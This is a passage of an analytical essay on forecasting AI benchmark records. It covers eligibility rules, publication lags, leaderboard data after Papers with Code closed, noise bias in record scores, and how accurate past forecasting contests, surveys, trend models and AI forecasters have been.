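But the reward model had trained on 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, which Lightman and colleagues added because they worried about overfitting to the 7,500 official training problems. They tested the system on the remaining 500, chosen at random, so the score is a fair estimate of its ability, though training on test problems broke the contest's rules.

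The record for 30 June 2023 was therefore 69.6%, which the same OpenAI model reached by majority voting without the reward model. This score fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. If the rules had allowed the 78.2% score, the outcome would have fallen at about the 64th percentile, and he would appear to have underestimated progress instead of overestimating it.

Rules about training data are hard to enforce because developers may not know everything in that data. Lightman and colleagues searched one of their training sets for MATH problems and removed the matches. They saw no clear signs of memorization but could not rule out that reworded copies remained. A ban on any exposure to test problems could disqualify almost every model trained on web pages. If the rule covers only deliberate training on those problems, some scores will be slightly inflated.

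A question also has to specify whether scores are dated by their publication or by the model's release. The Minerva paper gives a MATH score of 19.1% for davinci-002, an OpenAI model that was already publicly available. The record on 29 June 2022 was therefore 6.9% by publication date but at least 19.1% by release date, though forecasters could not have learned the higher figure from the scores published by then. If a list uses release dates, past records can change whenever somebody tests an old model, so only publication dates give a record that is settled on the closing date, apart from corrections.

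Changes to the benchmark also affect the record. According to Epoch AI's review of the 2025 forecasts, the maintainers of OSWorld, a test of computer use, have edited 10% of the task instructions since their large update in July 2025. Another 10% of the tasks rely on live web pages, so the same model may get a different score a month later.

If a question writer specifies one version of a benchmark, the record may stay flat because developers have moved to a newer version. Accepting scores from either version avoids that problem, but the record can then jump without any progress if the newer version is easier. If only the newer version counts, the record can fall, and a forecast that gave no probability to scores below the old record will then fail.

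### Results that nobody has published

The davinci-002 score was a hidden record because the model could already beat the published best, but nobody had published a test of it. Laboratories also deliberately keep results private. One forecaster knew GPT-4's MMLU score many months before OpenAI published it in March 2023, so they skipped the MMLU questions in two contests. In a later discussion, one commenter argued that forecasting markets should welcome inside information because it makes forecasts more accurate. Another replied that people who have promised secrecy must not use what they know, whatever the market's rules.

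Suppose that laboratories publish every result a fixed time ℓ after measuring it. If M*(t) is the record including unpublished results, the published record is

M(t) = M*(t − ℓ).

If laboratories publish results three months after obtaining them, then when a two-month question opens, outsiders are forecasting results that the laboratories already have.

In the earlier example of a benchmark at 60%, the record gained an average of 0.51 in log-odds a year. A three-month publication lag would put the unpublished record about 0.13 ahead on average, at roughly 63%. If the laboratories doubled the lag to six months, the published record would stay flat for three months while research continued at full speed, then resume its old pace, three months further behind. A change in publication policy, such as Anthropic's pause in November 2026, can therefore cause a flat stretch.

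Real publication lags vary, and laboratories leave some results unpublished. Someone who learns that a laboratory has a much stronger model should expect a larger jump if a new record comes. They should lower their estimate of the chance of no change only if the laboratory also seems likely to publish before the closing date.

### Old starting values and incomplete tests

Even the published record can be hard to establish. The website AI Digest asked forecasters to predict several benchmark records for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's review describes problems with the values for both the start and the end of the year.

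The survey first gave 55.0% as the current record on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark. OpenAI's o3 raised the record to 71.7%, but the organisers updated their reference figures only several weeks after the survey's release, and some respondents reasoned from the old figure. The record ended the year at 80.9%, which was 25.9 points above the old figure but only 9.2 above the new one. Using an outdated record is especially serious in a short-term forecast, because a point mass at 55.0% would have put the largest probability on a score that had already been beaten.

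On FrontierMath, the survey's starting score came from OpenAI's test of o3, while the final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI. The gain was 16.7 points, but it would have been 22.0 points if the survey had started from Epoch AI's own score for o3.

Scores can also arrive after the analysis. Epoch AI's review first gave the final OSWorld record as 66.3%, and its author later corrected the figure to 72.6%. The correction doubled the median forecaster's error, from 6.3 points to 12.6. The review's appendix still contains the old number.

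The result for RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, was incomplete. Each task is scored on a scale where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts, and the benchmark score is the average over the tasks. The survey used a score of 1.13 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but the testers had run the model on only five tasks. The estimated maximum score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 across tasks. The highest possible average is 1.82 for all seven tasks, but for five it is between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two are missing. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if somebody had tested them.

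An organiser can prevent some of these disputes by naming the tester, the version and a deadline for corrections in advance. Without such rules, a forecaster should allow for several possible answers. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the organiser will use a different tester whose score for the record-holder is lower, the forecast should give some probability to scores below today's listed record.

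### Leaderboards after Papers with Code

For years forecasters could look up many records on the website Papers with Code, which Coursera credits with 1,500 leaderboards. Erdil and Sevilla took their data from it, as did Ott and colleagues. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), Meta closed the site in July 2025. Its address now leads to the AI company Hugging Face's list of popular papers, which has no leaderboards. The old data remain available in an archive that is no longer updated.

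Several projects are trying to replace Papers with Code. CodeSOTA presents itself as a successor, so its account of the closure also serves to promote it. One developer has been rebuilding the site with AI agents that read papers, but began with influential papers already known to hold records. Such a list may give the right maximum, but it gives little information about how many attempts fell short. A forecaster who combines the old archive with a new, smaller list may also mistake the change in coverage for a slowdown in AI.

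Other projects cover a single field. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to collect 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. The pipeline found a few recent results that were missing from a well-known, hand-maintained leaderboard. It also misses results, because it can process only papers whose source files are on a public preprint server. About 80% of papers at three leading conferences were available there in 2022–2024. Some of its leaderboards may also mix results from incompatible tests.

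Most leaderboard datasets keep only the best results from each paper. *METALEAD* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) recorded all 3,568 results reported in 43 papers, for which an earlier dataset had 295. Of these, 1,919 were baselines (older or simpler methods included for comparison), 809 were proposed methods and 840 were variations on them.

Keeping only the best result is harmless as long as that result is eligible. If a leaderboard listed only the 78.2% from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, someone applying the contest's rules would have to discard it and miss the eligible 69.6%. Leaving out results also affects the share rule, which depends on the number of past attempts. Counting all 3,568 results would exaggerate that number, since many are repeats of older methods or minor variations, but counting one per paper can hide a long search for a good score.

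### Why the best noisy score is too high

A system that answers each of n questions correctly with probability p has an average score of p, but its score on a particular test varies by chance. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a system that scores 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points.

Suppose ten groups each test a system whose true score is 80%, and each test has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The average of the ten scores will be close to 80%, but the record is the highest of them. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the record will be about 82.8%. That overstates the best system's ability by 2.8 points, even though every test was fair.

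The errors are not fully independent, because all ten systems answer the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, and no system gains an advantage over the others. Let σ be the standard error, ρ the share of the error variance that the systems have in common, and Eₙ the average maximum of n standard normal draws. The expected bias is then

Eₙ × σ × √(1 − ρ).

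The common part does not add to the bias because it is as likely to lower all the scores as to raise them. The table gives the bias for 500 questions and a true score of 80%.

| Number of equal systems | Bias if errors are independent | Bias if half the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |

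If the ten groups publish their equally good systems one after another, they will set 2.9 records on average, counting the first. Some records therefore come from luck alone, and these make the next record harder to set. With half the variance shared, a new system whose true score is two points higher has only about an even chance of beating the best of the ten. If somebody retested the record-holder, its score would probably fall, but a running maximum keeps the lucky result unless the organiser replaces it.

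Records set by small margins are the most doubtful. Claude Fable 5.1's record on Humanity's Last Exam beat the previous one by 0.3 points, or about eight of the exam's 2,500 questions, while the standard error of each score is nearly one point. The result still counts as a record for a forecasting question, but it is almost no evidence that the newer model is better.

The same bias arises within a single laboratory. A group that tests ten settings of one system on the benchmark and publishes the best score has had ten chances at a high score, even if a leaderboard shows one entry. The group can avoid this by using separate questions to choose a setting, then running only that setting on the benchmark.

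### How well the evidence supports record claims

Many papers claim the state of the art on the basis of a small lead. Oh (2026), in *Position*, found that at major AI conferences, often more than 30% of papers have "state-of-the-art" in the abstract. To assess such leads, Oh compared the top models in pairs on ten public leaderboards as they stood by the end of 2025, usually 20 models and therefore 190 pairs per leaderboard. Each leaderboard ranks models by their average over several tasks or datasets.

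For every pair, Oh applied three tests to the model with the better average:

- **Size:** the average lead must exceed 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
- **Consistency:** the model must win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- **Stability:** reversing the ranking must require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

Oh called a comparison fragile if it failed any of the three. The share of fragile comparisons ranged from 39% to 75%, and was about 52% across all 1,702 pairs.

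| Leaderboard | Lead of first place over second | Fragile comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 0.08% | 39% |
| LiveBench (21 language tasks) | 1.41% | 44% |
| Open ASR (8 speech datasets) | 1.87% | 46% |
| TabArena Binary (30 data tables) | 0.09% | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error (72 time series datasets) | 1.32% | 75% |

A wide lead can still be fragile, because it can come entirely from one or two unusual datasets. Using more tasks did not help much either. When Oh used only seven of the 57 MMLU subjects, about as many comparisons were fragile as with all 57. Oh argues that this is because tasks in one benchmark often share sources, designs and grading methods, so they do not provide independent evidence.

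These figures do not mean that half of all records are due to luck, because a comparison can also fail when two models have different strengths, which is a real difference rather than noise. Oh's study also compared all pairs among the top models, whereas a record depends only on the new leader and the old one. On MMLU, comparisons among the top ten were more fragile than those among larger groups, so the problem may be worse among the models that set records. The study does not cover benchmarks with a single task.

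Time series forecasting, the field with the highest rate in Oh's table, has been examined more closely. In *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) compared eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks to find good settings. They found that slight changes to the set-up could overturn the belief that new models were improving on the state of the art.

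Their earlier preprint, *Position* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025), shows how this happens with five models and more than 3,500 networks. iTransformer had an average error of 0.57, and the next best model had 0.71. Without one dataset of brain recordings, the figures were 0.48 and 0.49. In another comparison, on six datasets and four forecast lengths, leaving out one length at a time produced three different winners. The team then built a sixth model, which had the best average rank, and tested whether the six differed reliably across the datasets. The p-value was 0.95, so the test gave no evidence that any of them was better than the others.

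Tuning also had a large effect. On one weather dataset, adjusting the settings of DLinear, a simple older model, cut its error by 15%. A new model can therefore appear to set a record because its developers tuned it carefully and ran the older ones with standard settings.

Ritzert found a related problem in graph machine learning, which deals with data about networks. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one older method was listed with a significantly worse score than another paper had already published for it. The figure is probably somewhat high, because Ritzert did not correct for the many comparisons in each paper and counted any difference as significant if neither paper reported a measure of spread. But the gaps were often large. In 38.5% of cases, using the best known score closed at least half the gap between the older method's listed score and the state of the art. A forecaster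 who takes the current record from the comparison table in a new paper may therefore start from too low a score, and may count the paper's own result as a record when an earlier one was higher.

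## How accurate have forecasts of record scores been?

In most published tests, people forecast a record score about a year or more ahead, so the results mainly show how well they predicted the size of the rise. Forecasters expected far too little progress in the earliest tests, but later results are mixed.

### From the 2021 contest to June 2023

In August and September 2021, Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind collected forecasts of the record scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June 2022. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over four yearly closing dates. The combined forecasts were 12.7% for MATH and 57.1% for MMLU, but the records were 50.3% and 67.5%, both far into the upper tails of the forecasts. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on Something Something v2, a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on a version of the image benchmark CIFAR-10 that tests resistance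 to deliberately misleading changes.

The contest's forecasts were still closer than the no-change forecast on both benchmarks. On MMLU the error was 10.4 points, compared with at least 13.6 for no change. The more serious fault was the contest's overly narrow ranges. Hypermind's cap on spread explains part of this, but Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety for a 2026 MATH forecast on a form without a cap, and the score Minerva reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

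The next round of forecasts, for 30 June 2023, was more accurate. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made the forecasts below in July 2022, and Hypermind's questions closed in mid-August.

| Forecast | MATH (record 69.6%) | MMLU (record 86.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind | Record within the forecast range | Median of 72.5% in July, record far outside the final range |
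| Steinhardt | Median of 73% | Median of 82% |
| Metaculus | Median of 74% | Slightly higher than Steinhardt's |

Steinhardt's medians missed by 3.4 and 4.4 points on the two benchmarks, while a forecast of no change missed by about 19 points on each. The MMLU record was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. Hypermind's MMLU median was below even Steinhardt's 74.2% estimate of the score from combining Chinchilla with Minerva.

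This was a much better result, but the two benchmarks were close to a single test, because GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a version of it with extra training set the MATH record. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months later, both outcomes would probably have been lower, and Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd might have looked too optimistic.

### The Metaculus tournament

A larger test used questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to over six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared those answers with Metaculus's combined forecast when each question closed to new predictions.

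Prieto found no overall bias across the 69 questions. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out. A test that mixes benchmarks with other measures of AI progress can therefore hide a bias in forecasts of record scores.

About 70% of the forecasts scored better than a uniform distribution. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on the site. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less effort. Prieto did not compare the forecasts with a no-change forecast, and neither did Metaculus in its own CRPS analysis.

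Accuracy did not vary clearly with the time between a question's closing and its resolution. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of one extra unit of time on the log score was −0.002 to 0.002. If the unit was a day, the score could still fall by 0.73 over a year, more than the average score itself. The result is therefore weak evidence that forecasts two years ahead are as good as those six months ahead.

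### Superforecasters and AI experts

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The MATH and MMLU forecasts were for 2024, roughly two years ahead.

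The table shows the probabilities that the two groups assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. QuALITY is a test of reading long texts. The last row concerns AI systems reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025.

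| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How badly the superforecasters did on the three benchmarks depends on how closely the outcomes were linked. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts implied a chance of about one in 740 that all three would occur. But one strong generation of language models could raise all three records. If the outcomes were linked as closely as possible, the joint chance was 7.2%, the lowest of the three individual probabilities. For the experts, the corresponding figures are one in 43 and 21.4%. The experts' results are therefore compatible with ordinary bad luck, which is a less likely explanation for the superforecasters' results.

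Some superforecasters were slow to account for a new record. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time those forecasts were due. They raised their forecasts in the final stage.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The groups' median forecasts did better than individuals. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. These comparisons also cover climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects, so they can't show which method works best for benchmark records.

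### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey asked 421 people to forecast five benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The starting scores in the table include o3's results. The fifth column shows the gain the median forecaster expected divided by the gain that occurred. The last column covers the minority of respondents who also gave an 80% range.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Expected gain as share of actual | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
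|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% | 76.5% |

The median forecast beat the no-change forecast on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where it missed by 7.1 points and the no-change forecast missed by 9.2. The median's largest miss was on Cybench. Based on respondents' reasons, Epoch AI suggests that some ignored the existing trend, while others thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill. The second group probably misjudged the publication rate rather than the models' ability.

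Forecasters overestimated the record score on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that software tasks suited the new reasoning models, and others that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb. The record had passed 90% by April 2026, but too late to count for the survey.

The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck. About a third of the survey's respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3's results. According to Epoch AI, their median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low, and the median of those who answered later was about 10% too high. Combining the two groups cancelled some of their errors.

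Of the 684 ranges that respondents gave at 80% confidence, about 81% contained the outcome. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than the number of ranges suggests, because they concern only five outcomes and respondents had seen much of the same information. The OSWorld figure may also predate the correction of that benchmark's final score.

The respondents were also not representative of AI researchers in general. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. However, respondents with these short timelines forecast the benchmark scores no more accurately than those with longer ones.

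Metaculus asked a version of the same question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* The last estimate from 22 forecasters was 42.4%, which was 1.7 percentage points too high. People can update their Metaculus forecasts as results arrive, so this was easier than forecasting once at the start of the year.

AI Digest is repeating the survey for 2026. It accepted forecasts until 25 January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The final scores won't be known until the year ends, so the new survey cannot yet show whether the 2025 result was typical.

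### Forecasts from trends

Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts in early 2025 for three of the same benchmarks. They worked in two steps. First they fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time:

rating = c × release date + d.

The ratings, called Elo scores, come from a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from ratings to benchmark scores:

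score = 1/(1 + exp(−(e × rating + f))).

The letters c, d, e and f stand for fitted constants. On RE-Bench, where scores can exceed 1, the curve was stretched to a maximum of 1.67. The first step uses only record-setting models. There are few of these, so it helps that the second step can use every model with both a rating and a benchmark score.

To test the method, they divided 38 older models into four groups by date, fitted the curves to the earlier groups and predicted scores in the next group. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly from release date to score. Replacing Elo with a summary of each model's results on many benchmarks cut the error to 8.2 points, but fewer leading models had the necessary results.

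However, these errors were measured only for models that set a record, so the test leaves out the flat months between records. Some test periods were also only two months long, so the results give little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

The team made two forecasts for January 2026, one for agents with a simple set-up and one for the best agents developers could build. The paper gives slightly different figures for SWE-bench Verified in different places, so the table shows both.

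| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best set-up | 2025 survey median | Record at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54–55% | 85–87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Only the forecasts for the best set-up are forecasts of the record, so the outcome of 80.9% does not show that the 55% forecast was wrong. The best-set-up forecasts were four to six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The survey's median was also too high on the first and too low on the second, by slightly more in each case. The trend forecasts may have been a little more accurate than the survey's, but two benchmarks are too few to tell.

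The survey did far better on RE-Bench. The team had warned that their method did not account for models that use more computing power to reason before answering, and that their data came only from agents with a fairly simple set-up. Forecasters who knew about o3 could account for the new kind of model.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when records would reach particular scores. They expected the SWE-bench Verified record to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026. Their curve was therefore too high in January, before the record's next jump, but nearly right about the date it would pass 90%. The RE-Bench record passed 1 in 2025, about a year before the central forecast of December 2026 but within the forecast interval, which spanned almost eight years.

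### AI systems as forecasters

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one of two recent benchmarks that test whether AI models can forecast progress in research, included 45 questions about benchmark scores. Models chose one of five ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and nearly always chose correctly, whether or not they could search files of earlier results.

These questions are too easy to show skill at forecasting records. If current scores are spread evenly within a 20-point range, a five-point rise moves only a quarter of the scores out of that range, so predicting no change would be right about three times in four. Some questions also asked for a particular model's score rather than the record. Ye and colleagues wrote separate questions about the next year's records but have not scored the answers.

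The other benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, including new benchmark results. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on advances that became public after the models' training data ended. When asked whether a described advance would occur by a given date, the models were right about half the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

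When asked for dates, all six models tended to answer too late, by a median of four to 26 months. A rule that gave every event the average date for the period did better than any of them. But no forecaster could have used this rule, because calculating the average requires knowing when the events happened. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the period was only seven months long, so the rule could never be far wrong.

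The way Wu and colleagues chose events also makes forecasts look too late. Suppose 100 possible advances are each equally likely to arrive at any time over the next ten years. A sensible forecaster gives a median of five years for each. If a test after one year includes only the ten or so that have already happened, each will have come at least four years before the forecast. Some of the models' lateness may be real, but their test cannot separate it from this effect.

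People forecast better than GPT-4o in a small comparison on 100 AI-related advances. Given the same background material, they got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, while the model got 52.5%, and their dates were also more accurate. Some may have half-remembered the results, although they were told to skip events they recognised. GPT-4o was also an old model by then.

CUSP includes one question about a future record. In April 2026, when the record on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld-Verified was 79.6%, Wu and colleagues asked models to predict when it would reach 83%. Every model predicted a date after May, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% that month. The rise was 0.25 in log-odds, well within the size of one ordinary jump on recent benchmarks, so the main uncertainty was when the next strong model would appear.

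AI systems have since improved at forecasting in general. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus competition in summer 2026, a difference far from statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a similar result on another test, ForecastBench. The poor CUSP results may therefore be out of date, but neither test was mainly about benchmark records, and nobody has shown that current systems forecast records well.

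### Are forecasters still too cautious?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) argues that forecasts are still biased towards slow progress. In August 2025, Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and forecast a FrontierMath record of 32% for the end of 2026. The record reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The 94% figure is for the corrected version of the benchmark, but the record on the original had already reached 50% in March.

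When Todd made this forecast, o3's score of 24% was already public. A rise from 24% to 32% is 0.40 in log-odds, about the size of one typical recent jump. A forecaster who expected several records in 16 months should have given a higher figure. Todd attributes the error partly to thinking in percentage points instead of on a logarithmic scale, and partly to expecting the faster progress since 2024 to slow down again.

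Other panelists made similar errors on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a record of 14% on the hard problems for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

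The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was a gain of four problems on a set of only 15. A reader of the article pointed out that each of the four best earlier models had solved one problem, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two problems. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.2 before the survey closed, so panelists could have known that a strong new model was available, though it had no published score on this test.

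METR, an AI evaluation group, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which covered most of the expected rise.

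Some forecasts have also been too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) check a scenario of very fast progress that they had helped to write. In the scenario, the SWE-bench Verified record rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual record reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected rise. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that progress across all their numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, then revised the estimate to about 75%.

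Each test used different people, so it is hard to tell whether forecasters have adjusted. The good results in 2023 and 2025 came largely from people who followed AI closely, and the 2025 respondents also expected rapid progress. The expert panel is broader, and its benchmark forecasts were still too low in late 2025. By spring 2026 its members had raised their estimates of AI's long-term impact, yet in the same survey they expected the METR record to rise only about as far by the end of the year as it did by early May. The bias toward low forecasts has probably shrunk among people who follow AI closely and persisted among experts in general. Todd's examples may overstate the bias, because a forecast that is too low can be scored as soon as the record passes it, while one that is too high can't be scored until its closing date.

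How to correct a one-month forecast depends on why the yearly forecasts were too low. If records are broken more often than forecasters thought, they should lower the probability of no change, but if the jumps are larger, they only need to raise the scores they expect after a new record. None of these tests scored the probability that forecasters gave to an unchanged record, so they do not show which correction is right. The most striking misses, on MATH in 2022, LiveCodeBench Pro and the METR measure, each involved one very large jump, which suggests that forecasters have underestimated the size of jumps at least as much as their frequency.
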